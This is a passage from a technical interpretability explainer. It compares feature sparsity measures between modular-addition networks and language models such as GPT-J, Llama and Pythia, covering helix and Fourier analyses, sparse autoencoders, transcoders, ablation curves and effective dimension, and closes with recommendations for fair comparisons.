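For addition, the helix recovered 86% of the effect of the actual activation, compared with 73% for PCA. It still beat PCA when Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted it on 80% of the numbers and tested it on the rest. When they fitted it to numbers in a shuffled order, it had no comparable effect, so having nine terms can't by itself explain the result. Removing the helix directions from the activation damaged addition about as much as removing the whole activation. These results are good evidence that GPT-J uses these waves to add.

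The evidence is weaker for other tasks. PCA did better than the helix on three of the five in the table, and for division the helix did no better than a polynomial. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that number representations may contain other structure. They also argue that the models add using the Clock algorithm, but could not isolate the wave multiplication it requires. The helix for a + b explained less of Llama's behaviour, and they suspect Llama also uses other methods.

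### Choosing the periods

In modular addition, the task fixes the list of possible frequencies because the numbers wrap round at 113. With ordinary numbers, which don't wrap round, the analyst has to choose a range of numbers and the periods to look for. This makes the four periods of the helix hard to compare with the five key frequencies of Nanda's network.

The range of numbers tested can affect which periods appear. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a peak at period 2 when they applied the Fourier transform to the numbers 0 to 359, but not when they added one more number. A wave of period 2 completes a whole number of cycles over 360 numbers but not over 361. They chose 360 because it has many divisors, and they acknowledge this sensitivity as a limitation. Later tests supported period 2, but Kantamneni and Tegmark chose period 100 partly because our number system is base 10.

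The range also changes the density. Four periods are 8% of the 50 frequencies available for 100 numbers, but 2.2% of the 180 available for 360 numbers. The figure for Nanda's network was 9%, so the language model looks about equally sparse when the analyst includes 100 numbers and about four times sparser with 360.

A search limited to whole-number periods can also miss related waves. Any pattern that depends only on a number's last digit can contain waves with periods of 10, 5, 3⅓, 2½ and 2. If a model had a separate feature for each of the ten digits, all five waves would be equally strong. Peaks at 2, 5 and 10 therefore don't by themselves show whether the model uses a few waves or ten digit features. Researchers would also have to check 3⅓ and 2½ to tell which it uses.

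Researchers also test a much smaller share of the possible inputs in a language model than in a modular addition network. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran all 10,000 additions, but they used one wording for each model and averaged the replacement tests over 100 pairs of prompts. A language model also processes numbers in dates, prices and addresses, and most of its activations have nothing to do with numbers. A Fourier score covers only the model's number representations, so it can't measure how sparse the whole model is.

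### Peaks that come from the text

*Convergent Evolution* shows that a peak can come from something other than a useful feature. The researchers found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, in older word embeddings, and in a simple count of how often each number appears in the training text. They also trained a transformer on text with every number replaced by one drawn at random according to these counts. The peaks remained, but a probe could no longer read a number's last digit from its embedding.

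Power at period 10 and its harmonics measures only how far apart the average embeddings for the ten last digits are, not how widely numbers with the same last digit scatter around their average. If the scatter is large in the directions that separate the averages, the groups overlap and a linear probe fails. The researchers prove that the power can be arbitrarily large while the probe does hardly better than chance.

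Random weights are a suitable baseline for a Fourier score in a modular addition network because they have no strong peaks. They are too weak a baseline for a language model, where number frequencies in the text can produce peaks without any arithmetic. A model trained on text with the numbers randomised would be a better baseline.

The tokeniser, which divides text into tokens, also helps to determine the periods. When the researchers trained transformers only on addition of numbers up to nine digits long, split into groups of three, the models learned clear features with periods 2, 5 and 10. Each group of three digits in the answer is a sum modulo 1,000 (plus any carry), and these periods divide 1,000. When every number and answer fitted into one token, the peaks varied with the optimiser and the seed, and probes stayed near chance. So part of the list can be derived from how the model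 writes numbers, but only for some tokenisers.

### Months that don't use a period of 12

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 to February. It uses waves with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, as in ordinary addition, although the task is modular addition and its mathematics suggests a period of 12.

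They confirmed this by moving activations between prompts. When they copied the relevant part of the activation from 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied it the other way, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. The model represents months on a circle, but the circle for the answer appeared only in later layers, after the addition. A researcher who saw the circle and assumed that the model used it to add would list the wrong features.

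Their neuron results are the closest match to those from modular addition. In layer 18, they found 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, that write strongly to the directions carrying the sum. Each responded periodically to the sum and wrote to waves of the same period. Switching off all 28 reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off the layer's other neurons reduced it only to 86%.

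These 28 neurons are highly specialised in period, like the 433 that Nanda and colleagues found. But Nanda and colleagues considered all 512 neurons in their network, whereas Feucht and colleagues first selected neurons by their overlap with the sum's directions, using a threshold of 0.4. When Feucht and colleagues kept only the 28, most of the lost accuracy came from problems with two large numbers, so they suspect that the threshold excluded neurons with longer periods. A lower threshold would add neurons, but nobody knows whether those would be equally specialised.

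### From a helix to other shapes

*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) retested the same three models with less room for the analyst's judgement. It estimated periods from the data and compared six named shapes with a cubic curve, accepting a shape only if the data favoured it over the curve by a factor of about 150 or more. In all 338 of the most clear-cut comparisons, the selected shape was either a ribbon, which is a helix whose radius changes with the number, or a torus. The paper treats this as refining the helix account, although the method could only choose among the shapes listed.

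They also tested whether each shape belonged to the concept they had probed. In 23 × 17, the last digit of the answer depends only on 3 × 7, so a shape found for that digit might represent the product 21 instead. They removed the directions for related concepts and checked whether the evidence for the shape grew stronger. The evidence grew stronger in 19% of 1,330 combinations of model, layer, concept and data treatment, and they classed the other 81% as inherited from related concepts.

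If two concepts share a shape, listing both would count one feature twice and make the model look less sparse. But 81% is probably too high an estimate of how often this happens. The rule counts a shape as inherited even when removing the related concepts changes nothing, and for some concepts, such as the last digit above, the arithmetic makes that result likely in advance. Inherited shapes also affected the model's answers about as often as the others, so a shared shape can still be a feature the model uses. Only 46 of the 1,330 combinations passed every test, including the test of whether the shape affected the answer.

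Longer additions may need a different list. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, as it added three ten-digit numbers and wrote the answer one digit at a time. In the last layer, activations formed ten clusters, one for each possible output digit, and each cluster was divided by whether the carry from the right was 0, 1 or 2. Positions also varied smoothly with the exact amount being carried. For example, if the columns to the right amounted to 1.51, the correct carry was 1. Mistakes were most common when this amount was close to a whole number.

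These results don't contradict the helix, which may exist in earlier layers. Wen and colleagues looked mainly at the last layer, where the next digit should dominate. But a natural list of features for their activations would contain digits and carries, while the list for two-digit sums contains periods. A count of the features a language model uses for addition therefore depends on the length of the numbers, the tokeniser and the layer, whichever sparsity score is used.

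## How can the comparison be made fairer?

Researchers can make the comparison fairer in four ways, though none can produce a full list of a language model's features. They can analyze the small network without using its known features, identify some of the features in a larger model, build a language model whose neurons are meant to be its features, or use scores that don't require a list of features. Each approach removes one difference between the two kinds of network but leaves others.

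### Hiding the answer

The simplest repair is to treat the modular addition network as if nobody knew its frequencies. The researcher trains the same type of SAE on both networks and scores both dictionaries in the same way, so both lists come from the same method. Because the small network still has a known list, the researcher can also calculate how much the method changes the score. Call this the distortion:

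D = S(N, F̂(A, θ)) − S(N, F).

As before, F is the known list and F̂(A, θ) is the list that the SAE infers from the activations A under settings θ.

In the modulo-53 test by Mackey and colleagues, the network mainly used 2 of 26 frequencies (8%), but 22 of the SAE's 28 latents (79%) represented addition. D for the share of the list in use across the whole network is therefore about +71 percentage points, so the SAE makes the network look far less sparse overall. Both frequencies (100%) are active on every input, but if the tiles hardly overlap, only about one of the 22 latents (5%) is. D per input is then about −95 points, so the SAE makes the network look far more sparse on each input.

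It would be convenient to subtract D from a language model's score and call the result its true sparsity. This would work only if the SAE distorted both scores by the same amount, which is unlikely for three reasons:

- The modulo-53 network had room to store its features without overlap, while a language model may have many features in superposition.
- A key frequency is active on every input, while some of a language model's features may be so rare that no latent ever represents them.
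- A key frequency moves round a circle of constant radius, which is easy to tile, while other features may be single directions that vary in strength.

These differences can change the sign of D. On Plascencia's planted data, the SAEs' codes were about ten times denser on each input than the true codes, whereas tiling makes a code sparser. Nobody knows which case a language model resembles more, so a researcher can't tell whether to adjust the model's score up or down.

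It is also hard to give both SAEs equivalent settings. An SAE with 16,384 latents on GPT-2 has about 21 latents per dimension. At the same ratio, an SAE on Nanda's transformer, which has 128-dimensional activations, would have about 2,700 latents, or 24 for each of the 113 possible answers, and could memorise the answers. Using 16,384 latents for both networks would be worse, because the small network has only 12,769 inputs.

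Probes have a similar problem. A researcher who didn't know about the frequencies might train a probe to detect whether the answer is 7. It would work, because the output layer already computes a logit for 7 from the waves, and with ideal waves that logit is highest when the sum is 7. Probes for the other 112 answers would work too, so the researcher would have 113 accurate probes for a network that uses five frequencies.

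### One count for several kinds of network

Bereska and colleagues came close to comparing inferred features with inferred features. They applied one SAE-based count to toy networks, to networks trained on algorithmic tasks, including addition modulo 53, and to Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Let pᵢ be latent i's share of all latent activity over the whole sample. Then

effective features = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

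Ten equally active latents have an effective number of ten, and a latent that is rarely or weakly active adds little to the total. The effective number was 12 for networks that reverse a sequence and 10 for networks that sort one. In one layer of Pythia-70M, about 21,000 latents were active at some point. The paper gives the effective number for that layer as 5,600 in the text and 10,000 in a figure caption.

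Even without that discrepancy, the counts would not show that Pythia uses hundreds of times more features than a sorting network, because the Pythia SAEs came from another research group and the settings differed. Bereska and colleagues recommend using the count to compare networks under identical settings, not as a literal number of features. In 100 toy networks, the count had a correlation of 0.94 with a reference value calculated from the network's weights. This is good evidence that the count ranks similar networks correctly but weak evidence that the counts themselves are accurate, because the correlation would be the same if every count were three times too high.

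Tiling could also distort the count. Bereska and colleagues define superposition as having more effective features than neurons. If the 22 addition latents in the modulo-53 test were equally active, they would count as 22 effective features in a 16-dimensional layer, so the layer would meet this definition even though it had spare dimensions.

The count is more useful for following one network over time. In Bereska and colleagues' modulo-53 network, it dropped sharply when the network began to generalise. Researchers could check whether it also drops at particular points in a language model's training, without assuming that the two networks' counts are comparable.

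### Known features for one task

Some researchers have looked for known features in models that do more than add.

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, studied models that had learned chess or Othello only from records of moves. The features to look for are known properties of the board, such as a knight on f3. Chess has 768 of these, one for each combination of 12 kinds of piece and 64 squares. To calculate coverage, the researchers found the single latent that best detected each property and averaged the F1 values. Their board reconstruction score measures how well many high-precision latents together predict the position. The best chess SAEs scored 0.48 for coverage and 0.85 for reconstruction, compared with 0.98 on both for linear probes. SAEs trained on a model with random weights scored only 0.11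 and 0.01. The chess SAEs' latents therefore held most of the information about the board, but no single latent reliably tracked a typical property.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, listed three attributes that describe each prompt in one language task for GPT-2. The model reads a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom met, Tom gave a pen to" and should continue with "Anna". The attributes are the recipient's name, the giver's name, and which name comes first. The direction for "the recipient is Anna" is the average activation over prompts where this is true, minus the average over all prompts. Makelov and colleagues used dictionaries of these supervised directions as a standard for SAEs. With some SAEs trained on the task's own prompts, they could change an attribute about as effectively as with the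 supervised directions.

That work relied on earlier research into which attention heads GPT-2 uses for the task. Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) automated this step in *SAGE*. Their method changes one attribute of a prompt, estimates which connections between attention heads affect the output most, and computes a supervised dictionary at those places. They applied it to Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B. On a task of continuing a repeated pattern, editing supervised features gave the intended answer in over 80% of cases. In Gemma, even at the places where editing SAE latents had the most effect, editing 16 of them succeeded in only 40% to 50% of cases.

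All three methods fix the features only for the chosen task. A list of pieces and squares leaves out whatever else the chess model represents, and the list for GPT-2 covers only names and their order. People also choose what goes on the list, and Makelov and colleagues object that the properties in the board-game tests, while meaningful to people, may not be the ones the model uses in its computation. The same objection applies to their own attributes, although they tried alternatives and found none that did better. SAGE finds the places automatically, but someone still has to name the attributes.

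Researchers can use these lists to test feature recovery and specialisation, but not to measure sparsity, because the task determines sparsity in advance. A chess position has at most 32 pieces, so at most 32 of the 768 properties, or about 4%, are true at once, regardless of the network. In the GPT-2 task, exactly three features are active on every prompt, one for each attribute.

### A language model with readable neurons

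Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (*Sparse Transformer*, October 2026) trained a testbed language model whose neurons are themselves meant to be the features. The model has five layers and 256-dimensional activations, and was trained on simple children's stories. Each layer has a block of 8,192 neurons, and only the 8 most active pass on a signal for each token.

Korznikov and colleagues make two claims about ground truth. The first is that the output of each neuron block is exactly a sum of 8 directions from a known list of 8,192, which is the pattern that SAEs assume. The second is that the neurons have clear meanings. In a test of 100 neurons, automatic descriptions predicted where the neurons were active with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for an ordinary model with the same loss and 50% for guessing.

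An SAE trained on one block's output had 8,192 latents and an L0 of 8. Both matched the true values, so the distortion in sparsity was zero. The reconstruction error was also low, at about 4%. But the average cosine similarity between a true direction and its closest latent was only 0.46, compared with about 0.24 for random directions. Since an SAE can have zero distortion in sparsity and still learn largely wrong features, researchers should report feature recovery alongside the distortion.

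A transcoder did better, at 0.71. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it predicts a block's output from the block's input instead of reconstructing the output from itself. The transcoder had the same form as the block, but this does not seem to be the only reason it did better, because it also did better with other values of L0 and other sparsity rules, where the forms no longer matched exactly. Transcoders may therefore be a better choice than SAEs for comparing inferred features in both kinds of network, although 0.71 is still far from full recovery.

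The testbed also allows an unusually fair comparison of specialisation. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense block of 1,024 neurons to imitate a sparse block of 8,192, and its error was about 8%. It took about 150 sparse neurons to account for 80% of a typical dense neuron's activity. The two blocks do nearly the same computation on the same text, and the same list applies to both, so a difference in task can't explain the loss of specialisation.

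However, the known list covers the neurons but not the attention layers or the running total of all the layers' outputs, on which researchers often train SAEs. The 35 models that Korznikov and colleagues released differ in width and in the number of active neurons, but they all share one random seed, so we can't tell from them how much the features depend on the seed. The model is also too small to represent much abstract reasoning or knowledge of the world.

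The model's sparsity is again a choice, because the experimenters set the number of active neurons to 8. That limit might lead the model to tile a continuous feature with many neurons, for the same reason that TopK SAEs do. The neurons would still be the model's real computing units, but counting them would overstate the number of features. Korznikov and colleagues did not test whether this happens.

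### Scores that need no list

An ablation curve shows how performance falls as a researcher removes parts of a network. Plotting one requires only parts to remove and a measure of performance, not a set of features, so the same procedure works on any network.

Sager and colleagues plotted accuracy against the share of neurons removed for their two networks, which added modulo 31 with the same Fourier algorithm. The ordinary network concentrates the computation in fewer neurons, while the equalised network spreads it over nearly all of them. When they removed the neurons with the smallest outgoing weights first, the ordinary network stayed above 90% accuracy until 62% of its neurons were gone, and the equalised network only until 20% were gone. When they removed neurons at random, the equalised network retained more accuracy. The order of removal therefore determines which network looks more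 dependent on a few neurons, and we can't tell from either curve that the networks use the same algorithm.

Training methods can also affect these scores. Sager and colleagues call a neuron nearly unused if its outgoing weights are less than a tenth of the average size for that layer.

| Training method | Addition modulo 31 | Language model with 30 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Adam with L2 regularisation | 33% nearly unused | 24% nearly unused |
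| The same, rebalanced for each neuron | 0% | 1.3% |
| AdamW | Not in this comparison | 0.9% |

The optimisers Adam and AdamW apply weight decay differently. Someone who trained the small network with Adam and L2 regularisation and the language model with AdamW would find sparsity of 33% and 0.9%, and might conclude that the small network was much sparser. Training both with the same method gives 33% and 24%, which removes most of the apparent gap.

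Effective dimension, another score that needs no list of features, estimates how many independent ways the activations vary. One method compares the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the proportion of points for which r₂/r₁ exceeds t is t^−d, so the median ratio is 2^(1/d), which is 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.07 in ten. Researchers often apply the method separately to the neighbourhood of each point and average the results.

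*Topological Signatures of Grokking* (Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2026) used this method to follow transformers as they learned addition modulo 197. The estimate rose to between 20 and 25 while the networks memorised, then fell to about 5 when they generalised. *Less is More* (2025) applied the same method to a modular addition transformer and to RoBERTa, an older language model. But it used 3,000 points and neighbourhoods of 64 for the small network, and 60,000 points and neighbourhoods of 128 for RoBERTa. The estimate can depend on both settings, so the results for the two models aren't directly comparable.

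A language model's dimension also depends on the text used to measure it, so a single reported number partly reflects the choice of text. In *Less is More*, further training on a set of dialogues clearly lowered RoBERTa's dimension on dialogues of that kind, but hardly changed it on Wikipedia or Reddit.

The value of 5 in Tang's networks is a local dimension and does not mean that the networks use five frequencies. If the activations depended only on a + b, a smooth curve through them would be one-dimensional, however many frequencies the network used. Counting the perpendicular directions that the waves occupy gives two for each frequency, or ten for five frequencies. Tang and colleagues point out that local dimension also misses the loop that the number embeddings form, and they used a separate topological measure to detect it.

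None of these dimension scores measures specialisation. In the network that He and colleagues trained, each neuron had a single frequency, and the waves for all 11 frequencies occupy 22 dimensions. If every neuron mixed all 11 frequencies, the waves could still occupy 22 dimensions, although no neuron would be specialised. Ablation curves depend on the individual neurons, but they measure how much the network's performance depends on each one, not which feature it contributes to.

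### What to match and what to report

A researcher comparing a transformer trained on addition modulo 113 with a language model such as GPT-2 can keep some conditions the same for both networks and needs to report the rest.

The comparison can allow the same rise in loss for the small network and the language model, unlike the Local Interaction Basis study, but it can't use the same range of L0 for both. If the SAE represents five circles as waves, it needs 20 latents, with about 10 active at a time, so the range for the small network should include 10. For language models, the best values have ranged from about 25 to 200, depending on the test.

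Repeating the training is much easier for the small network. Tang and colleagues trained each model in 8 to 10 minutes on a laptop's graphics card. A study of a language model usually has several SAEs but only one model, so its error bars leave out the variation between training runs of the model itself.

Both networks need a null baseline, including frozen-random SAEs. Fourier scores need a separate baseline because even noise has Fourier power. When Fel and colleagues studied how an image classifier responds to the orientation of curves, they kept the basic wave, replaced the rest of the signal with noise of equal energy, and repeated the analysis. They counted power as structure only if it exceeded what this altered signal produced.

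For the language model, the researcher also has to check that the text sample is large enough. Bereska and colleagues found that their count for Pythia-70M levelled off after about 20,000 samples.

| Condition | Modular addition network | Language model | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense of sparsity | Frequencies or latents in use overall, and active on each input | Latents in use overall, and active on each input | Match, and report both senses |
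| List length | 56 frequencies, plus the SAE's dictionary size | Dictionary size, and how many latents are ever active | Report, and include a score that unused entries don't change, such as IPR |
| L0 range | A range that includes 10 | A range that includes 25 to 200 | Report scores across the whole range |
| Seeds | Several networks, with several SAEs for each | Usually one model, with several SAEs | Match the number of SAEs per network, and report variation between networks separately |
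| Null baseline | Untrained network, and partly random SAEs | Model with random weights, and partly random SAEs | Match, and add a noise test for Fourier scores |
| Performance threshold | Loss may rise by 0.1 | Loss may rise by 0.1 | Match, and report the full ablation curve |
| Input coverage | All 12,769 pairs | A sample of text | Report the source and size of the sample, and whether the score has levelled off |
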